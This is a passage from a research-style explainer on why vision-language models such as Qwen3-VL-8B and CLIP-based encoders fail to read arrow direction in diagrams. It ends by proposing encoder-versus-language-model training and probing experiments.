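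Language models are also trained on few descriptions of arrows. Yoshida and colleagues searched the text used to train LLaVA-1.5 and had another language model judge which samples described an arrow's direction. It found 161 among 558,128 samples from the first stage of training (0.03%) and 646 among 665,298 from the second (0.10%). The search covered only the text of one older model's training data, so it can't show how many arrows were in the images or how newer models compare.

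### Why an edge is harder to store than a node

A few neighbouring patches contain a node's whole appearance, including its letter, colour and shape. An edge's line, however, may run through a dozen patches, and the ones in the middle show only a piece of line. The patch at one end shows the arrowhead but not the node where the line began.

Suppose node A in a diagram is connected to both B and C, and a patch beside A contains an arrowhead. The arrowhead may belong to either line. To find out which, the model has to follow the line from the arrowhead to its other end and identify the node there. A linear probe on a single patch can read the arrow's direction only if the encoder has already done this and stored the result in that patch. Otherwise the probe fails, even though the patches together still contain everything the language model needs to work out the direction.

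The encoder also has to process the image before the language model reads the question, so it can't know that the question will be about A and B. Five nodes have five colours, but there are 20 possible arrows between them. It may be more practical to leave the information about an arrow spread across separate patches and let the language model combine it once the question has named the two nodes. This would explain why edge properties become readable at the words that name the nodes.

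Qwen3-VL-8B was less accurate on questions about colour when it had to connect an edge to its endpoints. Choosing from the same eight colours, it was right about 95.5% of the nodes and 80.6% of the edges. To name an edge's colour, the model first has to identify which line connects A and B. Lines are also thinner than nodes, so some of the difference may be due to size.

Direction adds a further difficulty because only the arrowhead, a small detail at the end of the line, shows it. The whole line has the same colour, so the model can read the colour from any patch along it.

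### Why GPT-5.6 can read direction

GPT-5.6 did as well on Knossos route maps with one-way connections as on those with two-way ones, so direction is not an inherent weakness of VLMs. Its edge F1 on the one-way maps was 86.7, well above what it could get by guessing the directions (50) or always listing both (67). Place names on a generated map don't indicate which way a route runs, so GPT-5.6 must be reading the arrowheads.

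This fits the older results if models learn to read arrow direction from suitable training. A few hundred examples helped Qwen3-VL-8B, and training on 90,000 diagrams raised CLIP's scores from near chance to 86%. OpenAI may have trained GPT-5.6 on many more diagrams, used a better encoder, or both. GPT-5.6's internal vectors aren't public, so we can't tell from its success which part of the older models was at fault.

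The evidence suggests that both the encoder and the language model are at fault in the older and smaller models. Direction is very hard to read from CLIP's output, and retraining the encoder helps a great deal. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the encoder passes on at least some information about direction that the language model doesn't use without further training. Nobody has shown how much of this information the encoder preserves, so the remaining errors could come from either part.

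### An experiment that would decide it

A better test could reuse the 18,000 Knossos diagrams that Guo and colleagues have released, on which they trained Qwen3-VL-8B to write out whole graphs. One could repeat the training three times, updating only the language model and adapter in the first run, only the encoder in the second, and everything in the third. Each run should continue until its score stops improving. If the first run matched the third, that would mean the original encoder already preserved the connections. If it scored far lower, the encoder would be the bottleneck. The second run would show whether better visual tokens help a language model that hasn't been trained on these diagrams.

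Edge F1 also depends on finding the connections, so direction needs its own test. Researchers could use pairs of diagrams that differ only in the direction of one arrow, and train a probe to classify whether that arrow runs from A to B or from B to A. The probe should be given the two nodes and be able to attend to all the visual tokens, rather than to a single patch. The researchers would choose the layer on one set of diagrams, test the probe on new arrangements, and compare its score with the score on shuffled labels.

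Researchers could then copy the visual tokens from one diagram of a pair into a run on the other and measure how the probabilities of the two answers change. Unlike removing patches, this can give a result even when the model's accuracy is at chance. A model that always answers "from A to B" would score 50%, but if the probability of that answer fell slightly each time the arrow was reversed, information about the arrow's direction would be reaching the output. If the probe succeeded but the probabilities didn't change, the language model would not be using the direction.
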